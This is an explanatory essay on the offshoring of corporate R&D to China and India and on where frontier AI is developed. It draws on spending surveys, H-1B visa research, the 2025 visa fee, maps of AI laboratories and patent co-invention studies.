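# Relocation of Research and Development to Emerging Economies and Where Frontier AI Is Built

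## What research relocation means and what a frontier model requires

In research offshoring, a company places research and development (R&D) work in another country, either in its own offices there or with a contractor. The home country is where the company has its headquarters, and the host country is where the work is placed. Multinationals from North America, Western Europe and Japan had long run laboratories in one another's countries. From the 1990s they also opened a growing number in China and India, which were among the largest hosts by the 2010s.

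By late 2026, companies in China were releasing AI models some months behind the best American ones, but no company in India was doing so. Both countries had hosted foreign laboratories for decades, so hosting alone cannot explain the difference.

### Kinds of work, and ways of moving it

Statistical offices take their definitions of R&D from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The manual divides R&D into three kinds. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that aims at new knowledge with no particular use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process, and adds some knowledge along the way. In the manual's computing examples, a study of the general properties of algorithms for large amounts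 of real-time data is basic research, a study of the spam business that aims to reduce spam is applied research, and a start-up that turns researchers' code into a marketing product is doing development. Routine changes to a product do not count as R&D, and neither does copying a competitor's product. The same people in the same unit may do all three kinds of work, so the categories are harder to separate in practice than on a survey form.

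Of the $722 billion that businesses spent on R&D inside the United States in 2023, 79% went to development, 15% to applied research and 6% to basic research, according to NCSES, the statistics agency within the US National Science Foundation (*Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*). The split may differ for work abroad, but headlines about "research" moving to another country are usually based on totals that include a great deal of product engineering.

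It also matters who employs the engineers. A foreign affiliate is a company abroad that a multinational owns or controls. *Globalization of R&D and Developing Countries* (2006), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, uses "captive offshoring" for work that a company gives to its own foreign affiliate and distinguishes it from work given to an outside contractor abroad. That contractor may be a local firm or the local affiliate of another multinational. In India the typical captive office is a global capability centre, which a foreign company owns and uses for engineering, research or business services.

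UNCTAD defines offshoring to include both moving existing activities abroad and locating new ones there, which is broader than "relocation" in the sense of closing a laboratory in one place and opening it in another. Spending statistics rarely separate the two, though a count of projects gives some idea. Of just over 1,000 new foreign R&D projects on which UNCTAD had information for August 2002 to July 2004, 739 were in developing countries or in the formerly communist economies, and 563 were in developing Asia and the Pacific. Yet only 264 of the 2,584 research affiliates in a business directory in 2004 were in developing countries, so new work was going to places that had little of the existing work.

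Meanwhile, American multinationals kept increasing their R&D spending at home. *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises in 2023* (2025), based on an annual survey by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), shows that their R&D inside the United States grew 7.1% that year, to $476.6 billion. Individual laboratories may still have closed, which a national total would not show, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a wholesale removal of American corporate research. Mostly, companies added work both abroad and at home.

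### Which countries count as emerging economies

There is no agreed list of emerging economies. Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen (2018), in *The IT Revolution and the Globalization of R&D*, treat a country as an emerging market if the World Bank does not class it as high-income. That rule excludes Israel, which they single out as one of the most striking new research hubs. Grosse (2019), in *Innovation by MNEs in emerging markets*, includes Israel, South Korea and the Czech Republic, but concedes that all three belong to the OECD and that China "and perhaps India" may be the only emerging markets with a high level of R&D. Others, including von Zedtwitz and Gassmann (2016) in *Global Corporate R&D to and from Emerging Economies*, count countries outside the "Triad" of North America, Western Europe and Japan as emerging. A growth rate for "emerging economies" therefore depends a good deal on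 which countries are included, though all these definitions include China and India.

China's place among emerging economies now looks odd. In 1996 China spent 0.57% of its national income on R&D, slightly less than India's 0.63%, according to World Bank figures that Grosse reproduces. By 2015 China had reached 2.07% and India was back at 0.63%. China's share of world R&D spending rose from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. NCSES estimates that China first performed more R&D than the United States in 2024.

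Chinese companies are further behind in R&D than China as a whole. *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Chinese firms' share of global R&D in advanced industries rose from 4% to 13% between 2014 and 2024, while US firms' share rose from 42% to 52%. Still, China is no longer a typical emerging economy. It belongs in this history because it was one when the foreign laboratories arrived, and because its later rise is a large part of what needs explaining.

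### The spread of US research abroad since 1989

The best long series covers American multinationals, which must by law answer the BEA's surveys. Branstetter and colleagues use these data to report that US multinationals' R&D spending abroad grew sevenfold between 1989 and 2013. Grosse's table, which counts only affiliates majority-owned by the American parent, shows $7.9 billion in 1989 and $48.8 billion in 2013, about a sixfold increase. These figures are in current dollars, and US consumer prices nearly doubled over the period, so the real increase was three- to fourfold.

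The share of this spending that went to five rich countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, France and Canada) fell from 74% in 1989 to 43% in 2014. Branstetter and colleagues find that spending by US affiliates grew 4-fold in China and 25-fold in India from 2004 to 2014.

India's growth figure should be read with care because it starts from such a low base. American statistics showed only about $20 million of affiliate research there in 1999, which UNCTAD suspected was an underestimate. In Grosse's table, India had $3.2 billion in 2015 and China had $3.4 billion, each about 6% of the total.

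The newest official figures by country come from a different survey. NCSES's *R&D paid for by the company and others* reports that companies located in the United States performed $151.8 billion of R&D abroad in 2023, with India the largest host. For comparison, Research Money's *US companies performed 18% of their R&D in foreign countries* gives the main 2013 results from the National Science Foundation's survey of businesses.

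| Host country | 2013, $ billion (Research Money) | 2023, $ billion (NCSES) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.9 | 20.7 | 3.5 times |
| United Kingdom | 8.9 | 16.9 | 1.9 times |
| China | 5.8 | 13.1 | 2.3 times |
| Canada | 5.3 | 12.1 | 2.3 times |
| Germany | 8.6 | 10.2 | 1.2 times |
| All countries | 73.1 | 151.8 | 2.1 times |

ITIF's *Patterns of US-based Firms' Foreign R&D Investments* (2025) calculates that the total rose 62% after inflation. Spending in China grew only slightly faster than the average and has hardly grown recently; the NCSES table for 2022 also lists it at $13.1 billion. Spending in India rose from $18.3 billion to $20.7 billion in that one year, a larger increase than the net rise for the whole world.

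The share of R&D that US companies performed abroad barely changed between 2013 and 2023, going from 18% to 17%, though the mix of countries doing that work shifted. Some industries had moved R&D abroad earlier. Branstetter and colleagues report that in computers and electronics, overseas R&D spending rose from 10% of domestic spending in 1999 to nearly 20% in 2014.

The two surveys give very different figures. For 2023 the BEA counts $81.7 billion of R&D by majority-owned foreign affiliates, little more than half the NCSES figure, and it ranks India third, behind the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Those three countries made up 30% of the BEA total. *The Transatlantic Economy 2026* (2026), from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), uses the same data and gives $8.7 billion for the United Kingdom and $8.5 billion for Switzerland. That leaves roughly $7 billion for India,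 about a third of the NCSES figure for India. The surveys cover different companies and offices, but this may not explain so large a gap. Growth within one survey is safer evidence than any single level. Joining the two surveys into one trend is also risky. The five old host countries have about 32% of the NCSES total for 2023, and some of the fall from 43% may come from the change of survey.

Europe still hosts a very large share of US affiliates' research abroad, about 53% according to AmCham EU and about 46% according to the NCSES table.

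There is less data on companies from other countries. In von Zedtwitz and Gassmann's database of corporate research centres, the number of multinationals' centres in emerging countries grew fivefold between 2000 and 2015, while the number in the Triad doubled. Even so, more than half of Triad companies' foreign centres were in other Triad countries. German firms were slower than American ones to invest in research in more distant countries. UNCTAD notes that at the end of 2002, more than 90% of German firms' foreign research investment was in the United States and Europe.

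### What a frontier model requires

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time, so models soon lose the label. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called model weights. Training sets these weights, first by teaching the network to predict vast quantities of text and other data, then by teaching it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

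The inputs are research staff, compute, money, data and accumulated know-how, and some cross borders far more easily than others.

Researchers can emigrate if they get a visa, or they can stay put and join a foreign company's local office. Both happened on a large scale. While American firms were opening offices in India, the foreign share of the US information technology workforce doubled from 16% in 1993 to 32% in 2010, according to survey figures that Branstetter and colleagues cite. Compute is harder to move because advanced chips are physical goods that may need an export licence and a data centre with a great deal of electricity, although a user in another country can rent time on them over the internet. Money crosses borders in a day unless a government blocks the investment. Public web text costs almost nothing to copy anywhere, but privacy law can keep medical records or customers'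 conversations inside a country.

Know-how is the hardest input to track. Papers and published code circulate freely, but knowledge of which training runs failed, and why, spreads mostly through the people who were there. Economists call such unwritten knowledge tacit, and UNCTAD quotes a description of foreign direct investment as a "vehicle for carrying tacit knowledge". A knowledge spillover occurs when know-how reaches other firms without their paying its full value. How much those firms benefit depends on absorptive capacity, the ability of local firms and universities to understand and use outside knowledge.

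Software suits offshoring better than most engineering does. Branstetter and colleagues point out that engineers can write one component at a remote site, send it over the internet, and quickly test it and fit it into a larger system. Much of the work around an AI model, such as preparing data or writing tests, can be done this way. But a large training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, which favours one site or a few closely linked ones. The chips therefore mostly cannot be spread across countries the way the people who work on the model can.

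### Where the leading developers are, and what that leaves open

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three American companies with headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, in Hangzhou. India has no developer in either group, although US-based companies did more research there in 2023 than in any other foreign country.

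People often conflate who controls an AI company, where its researchers work and where its models are trained. A list of headquarters shows only the first, or at least where each company's management sits. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London but has an American owner, and Google has data centres on several continents. An engineer in Bengaluru can write code for a training run in an American data centre, on behalf of a company whose directors meet in California. India then has the researcher but neither the compute nor the control. A Chinese company can also keep its staff at home and rent compute in another country.

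Statistical agencies treat control differently. The BEA uses majority ownership as its test so that it counts only affiliates that the American parent "unambiguously" controls. The NCSES survey counts any company located in the United States, so a "US company" in its tables may be the American arm of a foreign parent.

The distinction matters in law because different rules apply to different parts of the arrangement. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Outbound investment screening, in which a government reviews or prohibits its own companies' and investors' deals abroad, applies to funding and ownership. A host government can impose a technology-transfer requirement, under which a foreign firm must share technology in return for access to the market. A company can also move its training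 runs to a country because the rules there are looser, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage, without moving its researchers.

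## Why companies put research in emerging economies

Before China and India became large hosts of foreign research, economists mostly gave two reasons for a company to do research abroad. The older reason was that a firm selling in a large foreign market needed engineers nearby to adapt its products to that market. Adaptation did not account for all foreign research, so researchers later added a second motive, knowledge-seeking. A company with this motive opens a laboratory where local firms or universities know more than it does, and shares what it learns with the rest of the company. Branstetter and colleagues give German chemical engineering and Japanese consumer electronics as examples of what firms once went abroad to learn.

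Adaptation still explains part of the research in China. Branstetter and colleagues interviewed American multinationals in 2015 and 2016 and found that companies with laboratories in China were redesigning Western technology for a market that was large, growing fast and unlike those of rich countries. These companies also valued the number, price and quality of Chinese engineers. In India, the interviewees talked mainly about engineers. Knowledge-seeking explains research in India poorly, because it predicts that firms will go to places that are ahead of them, but American companies were not going there to learn from Indian firms or universities.

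### The software explanation

Branstetter and colleagues argue instead that US multinationals ran short of programmers. Before the 1980s, improving a product usually required expensive changes to its mechanics, electronics or chemistry. By the 1990s, microprocessors and sensors were cheap enough to put in ordinary goods, so manufacturers could improve a car or a medical device by changing its code. Software's share of US patents rose from 5% in 1990 to nearly 40% by 2015. In carmaking, aerospace, medical devices and pharmaceuticals, the firms that relied more on software did better than their rivals. Companies that had never been software businesses therefore began to compete for programmers.

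Software is also modular, so a remote team can build one component of a larger system. Computer makers such as IBM once produced every part of a new machine themselves. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the industry settled on standard designs and standard connections between components, which allowed firms in different regions to each make one part. Programmers also built up huge libraries of ready-made routines that they could combine into new features. These changes made it possible for companies to use engineers on the other side of the world, but they don't explain why companies chose to do so.

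Companies put research in emerging economies because technical workers were scarce at home, according to Lee Branstetter and colleagues. In a survey of US college graduates, the number of programmers, computer scientists and electrical engineers grew by 112% between 1993 and 2010, compared with 70% for the workforce as a whole. Immigrants filled many of the new jobs. In an earlier study, Ashish Arora, Branstetter and Matej Drev argued that Japanese information technology firms lost ground to American ones partly because Japan's closed labour market left them without enough software engineers.

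This is the weakest step in the argument. Such fast employment growth shows that demand for programmers was rising. But a shortage should also have raised their pay faster than other graduates' pay, and Branstetter and colleagues do not report whether it did.

Finally, firms went where engineers were plentiful. In 2016, Indians accounted for 62% of applications for new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for graduates, and Indian and Chinese students together earned 18% of science and engineering doctorates from US universities. Branstetter and colleagues treat these emigrants as the top end of a much larger pool of talent, most of which stayed at home. A company could hire from that pool without anyone needing a visa by opening an office in India. There it found many people with basic software skills, the kind it already understood but could not get enough of. Much of the technical direction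 still came from outside India, whereas in a knowledge-seeking laboratory the host country supplies the ideas.

If this is right, the growth should come from software-heavy companies investing in software-heavy countries. Branstetter and colleagues tested this by comparing the top tenth of multinationals, ranked by their software patents, with the rest. They measured each country's software specialisation by software's share of its US patents, excluding the firm's own patents. They estimate that the change in R&D spending in India between 2004 and 2014 was 58% larger for a software-heavy multinational than for the others. Their model predicts that software-heavy multinationals' R&D in Mexico would have grown by 26% if Mexico had specialised in software as much as India did. Much of the increase came from companies starting research in a country where they had done none before.

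The pattern holds after controlling for average pay, tax rates, the number of graduates and the size of the economy. But the model accounts for only about 2% of the variation in growth across firms and countries. A country's patents also include those from other multinationals' laboratories there, so part of the pattern may come from companies following one another. Branstetter and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and say they have not proved causation.

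### How far wages explain it

Low pay is a rival explanation, and interviewees repeatedly mentioned the low cost of Indian software engineers. Branstetter and colleagues compare average compensation per worker at US multinationals by country. Across all industries, US pay is in the middle of the range. In computers, electronics and electrical equipment, workers at the American headquarters earn much more than those at foreign affiliates, and workers in India and China are among the lowest paid. But these averages include factory and office staff as well as engineers. The pay gap for research engineers may be narrower, since Branstetter and colleagues expect skilled research staff to be relatively well paid both at headquarters and at affiliates.

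US multinationals also expanded research in Israel, where engineers are not cheap, so low wages are not the only reason companies move research abroad. By 2015, India, China and Israel together had 18% of these companies' foreign R&D. Interviewees attributed the expansion in Israel to the quality of its engineers. Israel's army tests its conscripts and sends the most gifted to units such as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence, where they get intensive training in computer science. Many later go into the technology industry.

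Low wages are also a poor explanation for why companies chose India over other poor countries. Interviewees mentioned English and the large Indian diaspora in the United States, which made it easier to fit Indian staff into American teams. But a country with many good engineers will usually also have cheaper ones, so comparing countries cannot fully separate the desire for talent from the desire for lower wages. Sudden changes in companies' access to engineers at home provide a better test, and American visa policy has caused several.

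### What companies did when the visas ran out

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreigner for three years, renewable once, in a job that normally requires a degree. The employer applies for it, and the law caps the number of new visas for private companies. For most of the 1990s the cap was 65,000 a year and applications rarely exceeded it. Congress then raised it to 195,000 for a few years, but it went back to 65,000 in 2004. Congress soon added 20,000 visas for people with graduate degrees. Companies have used up the whole allowance every year since 2004. It lasted 184 days for the 2005 fiscal year, 56 days for 2007 and three days for 2008. For 2010 to 2012 it lasted between 236 and 301 days, but from 2014 to 2019 it ran out within a week each year.

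Restrictions on high-skilled immigration could either increase or reduce offshoring by multinationals. Companies might hire abroad the people they could not bring in. But immigrants also help their employers set up offices in the countries they came from, so fewer immigrants could mean less offshoring. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) measured which effect was larger.

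Glennon linked four sets of records on 2,263 American multinationals. The first was confidential BEA survey data on their foreign affiliates from 1994 to 2014. The second was 6.4 million records, published by the Department of Labor, of the form an employer must file before it can ask for a visa. The third was 3.3 million visa petitions, obtained through a freedom of information request, and the fourth was US patents. The study depends on linking the forms to the petitions. Employers can file as many forms as they like, so the forms show how many foreign workers a company wanted, while the petitions show how many it got.

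The first test uses the 2004 cut. Glennon defined a firm's H-1B dependency as the number of applications it filed in 2001, when the cap was not a constraint, divided by its number of US employees. If visa limits push jobs abroad, the affiliates of dependent firms should have grown faster after 2004 than those of other firms. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(affiliate employment) = firm effect + country effect + year effect + β × (H-1B dependency in 2001) × (1 from 2004 onwards, 0 before)

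The firm and country effects control for lasting differences between companies and between places, and the year effect controls for anything that affected every company at once. β then measures the extra employment after 2004 at firms that had relied on the visa.

Glennon compared firms that had filed no visa applications with the most dependent firms, which had filed at least 1.58 per 100 US employees, and estimated a coefficient (β) of 0.274. The paper reports this as 27% more affiliate employment, using the common approximation for log coefficients. The exact conversion gives about 32%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 57%. Firms that used the visa less showed no significant effect, so the result came from a fairly small group of heavy users.

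The growth was also uneven across countries. The table converts Glennon's estimates from logarithms into percentages.

| Location of affiliates | Extra employment after 2004 for each percentage point of H-1B dependency |
|---|---|
| All countries | 6% |
| China and India | 25% |
| Canada | 11% |
| All countries except these three | 4% |

One percentage point is a large difference here because the average firm's dependency was only 0.18. Most of the missing workers came from China and India. Canada appears because it is close to American headquarters and admits skilled immigrants more easily, so a company can place an Indian engineer in Vancouver when it cannot bring that person to Seattle. The most dependent firms also moved a larger share of their total workforce to these three countries, though not to foreign countries in general.

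Most of these figures count all affiliate employees. The data report research staff separately only every five years. The number of research staff grew by a similar amount at the most dependent firms, but this estimate is less certain because it rests on so few observations. In a group of 25 countries where US multinationals were most active, the most dependent firms were also about 6 percentage points more likely to start R&D in a new country by 2013.

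Something other than the lower cap might have affected dependent firms around 2004, most plausibly the dot-com crash, which hit technology companies shortly before the cap fell. To address this, Glennon compared firms within the same industry and checked their earlier growth. The gap between dependent and other firms was not significant before 2005 and mostly widened after that. An immigration lawyer told Glennon that clients had not expected the cut to matter, which makes it less likely that companies had begun moving jobs in advance.

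The second test uses the visa lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008, which the government held because so many petitions arrived in the first few days (150,000 and 163,000). For each firm, Glennon subtracted the visas received from the visas applied for, and divided the shortfall by the firm's US workforce. A shortfall equal to 1% of the workforce raised the growth of affiliate employment by 12% to 16%, measured from 2005 to 2011 or later. The effect by 2010 was smaller and not statistically significant. The shortfall was not entirely random, because a company that wants more foreign workers also tends to have a larger one, so Glennon controlled for the number of applications. The results were similar without that control.

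Glennon calculated from these results that companies created about 0.3 foreign jobs for every position they could not fill with a visa. Glennon calls this a likely lower bound because it leaves out affiliates in countries new to the firm, companies founded after the cap tightened, and foreign multinationals. The version that *Management Science* published in 2024 has a higher figure of 0.42 foreign employees for every petition that lost the lottery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025). The figure was 0.9 for the most globalised firms, according to Fortune (2025).

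If the government refuses a company 1,000 visas, its foreign affiliates employ about 300 more people than they otherwise would have, based on the 2020 estimate. The increase is 420 based on the published average, and 900 for one of the most globalised firms. The new jobs could be in any country where the company has an affiliate. The calculation does not show what happened to the other 700, 580 or 100 positions. The company might have hired Americans, used a different visa or left the work undone. A thousand refusals is far outside the normal range, because the average multinational in the study filed only about 12 applications in 2001.

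A later change in visa policy had a similar effect. In 2017 the first Trump administration tightened the rules, and denials rose 41% from one quarter to the next. Brinatti and Guo (2024), as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, estimate that Canada received one extra application for permanent residence for every four American denials. Canadian firms that had hired immigrants before took on more of them, along with about one more Canadian-born worker for every two additional immigrants. These engineers moved to a third country and many joined Canadian companies, so American firms did not keep all of this talent by moving jobs abroad.

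### Cost against talent

The visa studies are evidence that companies wanted particular people more than they wanted low wages. The companies in Glennon's data tried to bring people to the United States and pay them there, and expanded abroad when they could not. A firm seeking only cheap labour could have hired engineers in Bengaluru from the start and avoided the legal bills and the visa lottery. It is also hard to explain by pay alone why Canada was one of the three main destinations.

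Critics of the H-1B programme, however, argue that employers use it to hire foreigners more cheaply than equally skilled Americans. On that view, losing a visa makes the American job more expensive, and moving it abroad restores the saving. The Congressional Research Service points out that neither Glennon's study nor the Canadian one examines whether the skills were scarce in the United States. Both show that companies can replace a worker in one country with a similar worker in another, which could happen with or without a shortage.

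"Shortage" is an imprecise word when pay can adjust. If American programmers' salaries had doubled in 1998, more students would have trained as programmers, though this would have taken several years. Companies lacked a large number of engineers at roughly the salaries they were already paying, and India and China could supply them. Talent probably mattered more than wages to the choice of country, since many countries had low wages and few had so many engineers. Wages then helped to determine how many people a company hired there. Branstetter and colleagues accept that companies had several motives and do not estimate how much each contributed.

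### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. In 2017 the filing fee was between $1,710 and $6,460. Commentators quickly used Glennon's results to predict the effects, and Fortune reported concern that companies would respond by moving jobs abroad.

Companies and their lawyers said much the same. Gulf News' *$14.1 billion cost of H-1B visa?* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta, Google and Oracle were evaluating expansion in Canada, Eastern Europe and India. It also quotes a lawyer whose corporate clients called the H-1B fee unworkable and wanted to look at other countries. Such statements are weak evidence because companies can consider an expansion without committing to it, and employers who want more visas have a reason to warn that jobs will leave. Amazon said in 2017 that it was assessing whether to place staff outside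 the United States, but that does not show how many people moved or whether they would have moved anyway.

*Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania, provides the best available projection. The fee applied only to workers outside the United States, who are about 60% of those employers register for the visa lottery. In the model, a company pays the fee if the worker is worth at least $100,000 more to it over six years than the alternative. Spread evenly over that time, the fee is about $16,700 a year, or 16% of the average salary offered to these workers.

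On that basis, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that employers would pay for between 30% and 56% of the workers the fee covered. The low figure applies if H-1B workers cost as much as comparable Americans, and the high one if many cost less. The effect of a fee therefore depends heavily on whether employers hire these workers for their lower cost or their talent. The projection covers only who would get American visas, not hiring abroad.

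The 2025 fee may have a different effect from the 2004 cut, which reduced the number of available visas by two-thirds. The fee left the cap at 85,000, and demand had been so far above the cap that companies might still have filled every place. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Britta Glennon on a replacement fee that the government proposed in August 2026. Glennon thought that employers might fill every place at first, but that large firms and experienced workers would take a greater share. If the 2025 fee worked the same way, some companies would still lose the people they wanted and might hire them abroad, while others would gain. The total number of jobs moved could be smaller than the 0.3 or 0.42 figure suggests, because the fee might change who received visas more than how many were issued.

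Courts also ruled against the fee. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, did so in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states. In July, an appeals court declined to keep the fee in place while the government appealed. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports a similar ruling in California, where the judge found that federal agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure. A company deciding where to build an office for the next ten years might reasonably have waited to see whether the fee would last.

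It is hard to judge from headcounts alone whether the fee has already increased hiring in India and Canada. US companies' research spending in India was already growing fast before the fee, so another increase in 2026 would not by itself show that the fee had an effect. Researchers would need to compare firms that relied heavily on the visa with similar firms that did not, as Glennon did for 2004. The Congressional Research Service warns that this can require years of data. The BEA did not publish its 2023 figures on foreign affiliates until 2025, and on the same schedule the 2026 figures would appear in 2028.

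The people most likely to work on frontier AI largely escaped the 2025 fee. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that 1% of the workers subject to the fee had a doctorate, compared with 7.8% of exempt workers. For a master's degree or higher, the shares were 11.5% and 63.8%. Exempt workers were more educated because most had come to the United States as students and were already there. The fee covered 71% of the Indians whom employers registered but only 16% of the Chinese. It was therefore more likely to push ordinary software jobs towards India than to send AI researchers back to China.

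The proposed replacement fee could apply to more workers. The Department of Homeland Security set it at $103,265, this time through the normal rulemaking process. According to Osmonbekov, the department divided about $8.8 billion in yearly immigration costs by the 85,000 capped visas. The fee would cover those costs only if every capped visa carried it, including visas for new graduates of American universities. Large companies could respond by placing these graduates in Vancouver or Toronto. Startups have fewer alternatives when a visa is refused, and Glennon cited research in which startups that lost H-1B workers became less likely to patent, find a buyer or list on the stock market.

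## Which work moves abroad and which stays at headquarters

Engineers at a company's foreign office in Bengaluru or Vancouver might maintain old billing software, design a chip or run their own research programme. Spending and headcount figures combine all of these, so researchers have used lists of laboratories, staff profiles and patents to work out how companies divide the work.

### American AI laboratories in 2019 and 2020

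Heston and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity*, studied Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They used websites and news reports to list the companies' AI laboratories as of October 2019, then checked the list with company representatives. Amazon had moved its AI researchers into product teams and Apple did not discuss its AI research publicly, so the list covers only the other four. Those four had 62 laboratories, 42 of them (68%) outside the United States. Europe had 19% of the total, China and Israel 10% each, and India 8%.

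AI staff, by contrast, were mostly in the United States. In May 2020, Heston and Zwetsloot counted employees at all six companies who listed at least one of 46 AI skills on LinkedIn. The skills ranged from PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, to data science in general. By this measure, 68% of AI staff were in the United States, and nearly half of the worldwide total worked around San Francisco or Seattle, where five of the six companies have their headquarters.

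The two results are compatible because a count of laboratories ignores their size. Facebook's Paris laboratory had six researchers when it opened and later grew more than tenfold. Companies may also do a good deal of AI work outside anything they call a laboratory. Judging by the staff figures, most American corporate AI research had not left the country, though a count of laboratories alone would suggest that it had.

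The staff figures probably overstate the American share somewhat, because LinkedIn is far more popular in the United States than in China. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen each appeared to have fewer than 500 AI staff, although there were laboratories in or near them. The list of skills was also deliberately broad. It included "chatbot", for example, so it must have picked up many people who used AI without doing research on it.

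Heston and Zwetsloot sorted the laboratories by whether they did basic research, applied research or development. About 85% of laboratories in North America and Europe did some basic research, and fewer than 15% concentrated on development. In other countries, such as India and Israel, a large majority of laboratories concentrated on applied research or development.

The evidence on what type of work each laboratory does is weaker than the location data. Heston and Zwetsloot relied on press releases and news coverage, and did not visit the laboratories or interview their staff. More than half of the laboratories did at least two types of work. The regional difference may also partly reflect which companies went where. Facebook's laboratories did almost only basic research, while Microsoft's leaned towards development, and IBM and Microsoft were more active outside North America and Europe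 than Google and Facebook were. India's 8% is about five laboratories, so reclassifying one would change its profile by 20 percentage points.

The pattern also had exceptions. When Google opened an AI centre in China, it said the centre would focus on basic research. Google's laboratory in Ghana did both basic and applied research.

By 2026 the CSET map was out of date, most obviously in the companies it covered. Of the three developers with the strongest public models, the sample included only Google, since OpenAI was left out and Anthropic did not yet exist. The broader finding about staff has held up better, at least for corporate research in general. US multinationals did about 83% of their R&D at home in 2015, down from 92% in 1989 (Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen, 2019, *The Rise of Global Innovation by US Multinationals Poses Risks and Opportunities*). The separate NCSES survey gives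 almost the same domestic share for 2023.

### International co-invention

An American patent lists every inventor's address, so it shows whether a team worked in one country or several. Branstetter, Li and Veloso (2013), in *The Rise of International Co-invention*, define "international co-invention" as researchers in different countries combining their skills to produce a patented invention. They searched nearly four million US patents granted from 1975 to 2010 for those with at least one inventor living in India or mainland China.

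| | Inventor in India | Inventor in China |
|---|---|---|
| US patents granted by 2010 | 7,754 | 12,419 |
| Patents owned by companies | 5,716 | 9,744 |
| Share of company patents owned by US multinationals | 70% | 29% |
| Share owned by other foreign companies | 12% | 48% |
| Share owned by local companies | 18% | 23% |
| Largest owner | General Electric (464) | Hon Hai, also known as Foxconn (2,958) |

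Foreign companies owned about 60% of all these patents in each country, where the total includes patents owned by universities and individuals. Many came from entirely local teams employed by multinationals, and a large and growing share came from teams that also had members in other countries. Such international teams are unusual. More than 90% of US patents with American inventors have only American inventors, and the same is true for Japan. When South Korea and Taiwan began to patent heavily in the late 1980s and 1990s, almost all of the work came from entirely local teams. India and China were patenting at an earlier stage of development than South Korea and Taiwan had been, and the role of foreign companies helps explain how they could.

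Hon Hai, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, has a large effect on the figures for China because it owned 30% of the company patents. Without it, Chinese companies' share would be about a third. American companies also tend to patent more at home, which exaggerates their role in US data, although Branstetter and colleagues found the same main patterns in European patents.

Branstetter and colleagues judged the quality of the work by counting how often later patents cited each patent, leaving out citations by the same company. Valuable inventions tend to attract more citations. Among patents from India, those owned by multinationals received 45% more citations than those owned by Indian companies.

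They also compared multinationals' Indian patents with patents that the same companies had produced in their home countries, in the same technology class and the same year. The model, slightly simplified, is:

expected citations = patent age × exp(firm effect + year effect + technology effect + β₁ × co-invented + β₂ × all-Indian team + other controls)

Co-invented Indian patents received 19% fewer citations than similar patents from the company's home country (β₁ = −0.212), and patents from all-Indian teams received 20% fewer (β₂ = −0.229). The gap was a little smaller at the 21 companies with the most Indian patents, and for their all-Indian teams it was not statistically significant.

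Experience did not clearly close the citation gap. For co-invented patents, the gap was no longer significant once a company had been patenting from India for more than five years. For patents by all-Indian teams, it faded in years six to ten, but at companies with more than ten years of experience, these patents received 31% fewer citations. Multinationals' patents from China, by contrast, received about as many citations as those from their home countries. Branstetter and colleagues had no explanation for the difference between India and China.

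The Indian results are consistent with headquarters doing more of the fundamental work. Jerry and Marie Thursby found a similar pattern when they surveyed 248 heads of R&D at American and European multinationals, who said they tended to place "new science" in rich countries and "familiar science" in emerging ones.

Interviews in both countries revealed more variety. At some companies, the main ideas and the research agenda still came from abroad. At others, local teams had conceived and completed whole projects with very little Western input. Local engineers often led the redesign of Western products for local customers. Even at laboratories with a lot of independence, the leaders were often expatriates or people who had studied and worked in the United States.

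The share of US multinationals' patents with inventors in more than one country rose from under 2% in 1980 to over 10% in 2014, according to a 2019 paper by Branstetter and colleagues. Inventors outside the United States contributed to more than 36% of IBM's patents in 2015. These figures describe companies in general, and patents are a poor guide to AI work. Only about 10% of the patents from India before 2007 were for software.

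### How companies limit what each site knows

Dividing a modular project between countries also protects its design from competitors. A lead research centre, often in the United States, assembles the components, so an engineer at another site may understand one component very well without knowing how the whole product works. A local competitor that hires that engineer learns only part of the design.

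Minyuan Zhao proposed an explanation in 2006 for why multinationals were willing to do research in countries with weak patent protection. As Branstetter and colleagues summarise it, companies rely on tightly connected internal technology as a substitute for legal protection. An invention from a company's Beijing office may be worth little to anyone who lacks the related inventions from its other offices.

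Zhao's evidence was that multinationals' later patents cite the companies' own inventions from developing countries unusually often, as one would expect if those inventions were mainly useful inside the company. But engineers may also cite colleagues' work simply because they are familiar with it, so the citations do not prove that companies divide projects to keep secrets.

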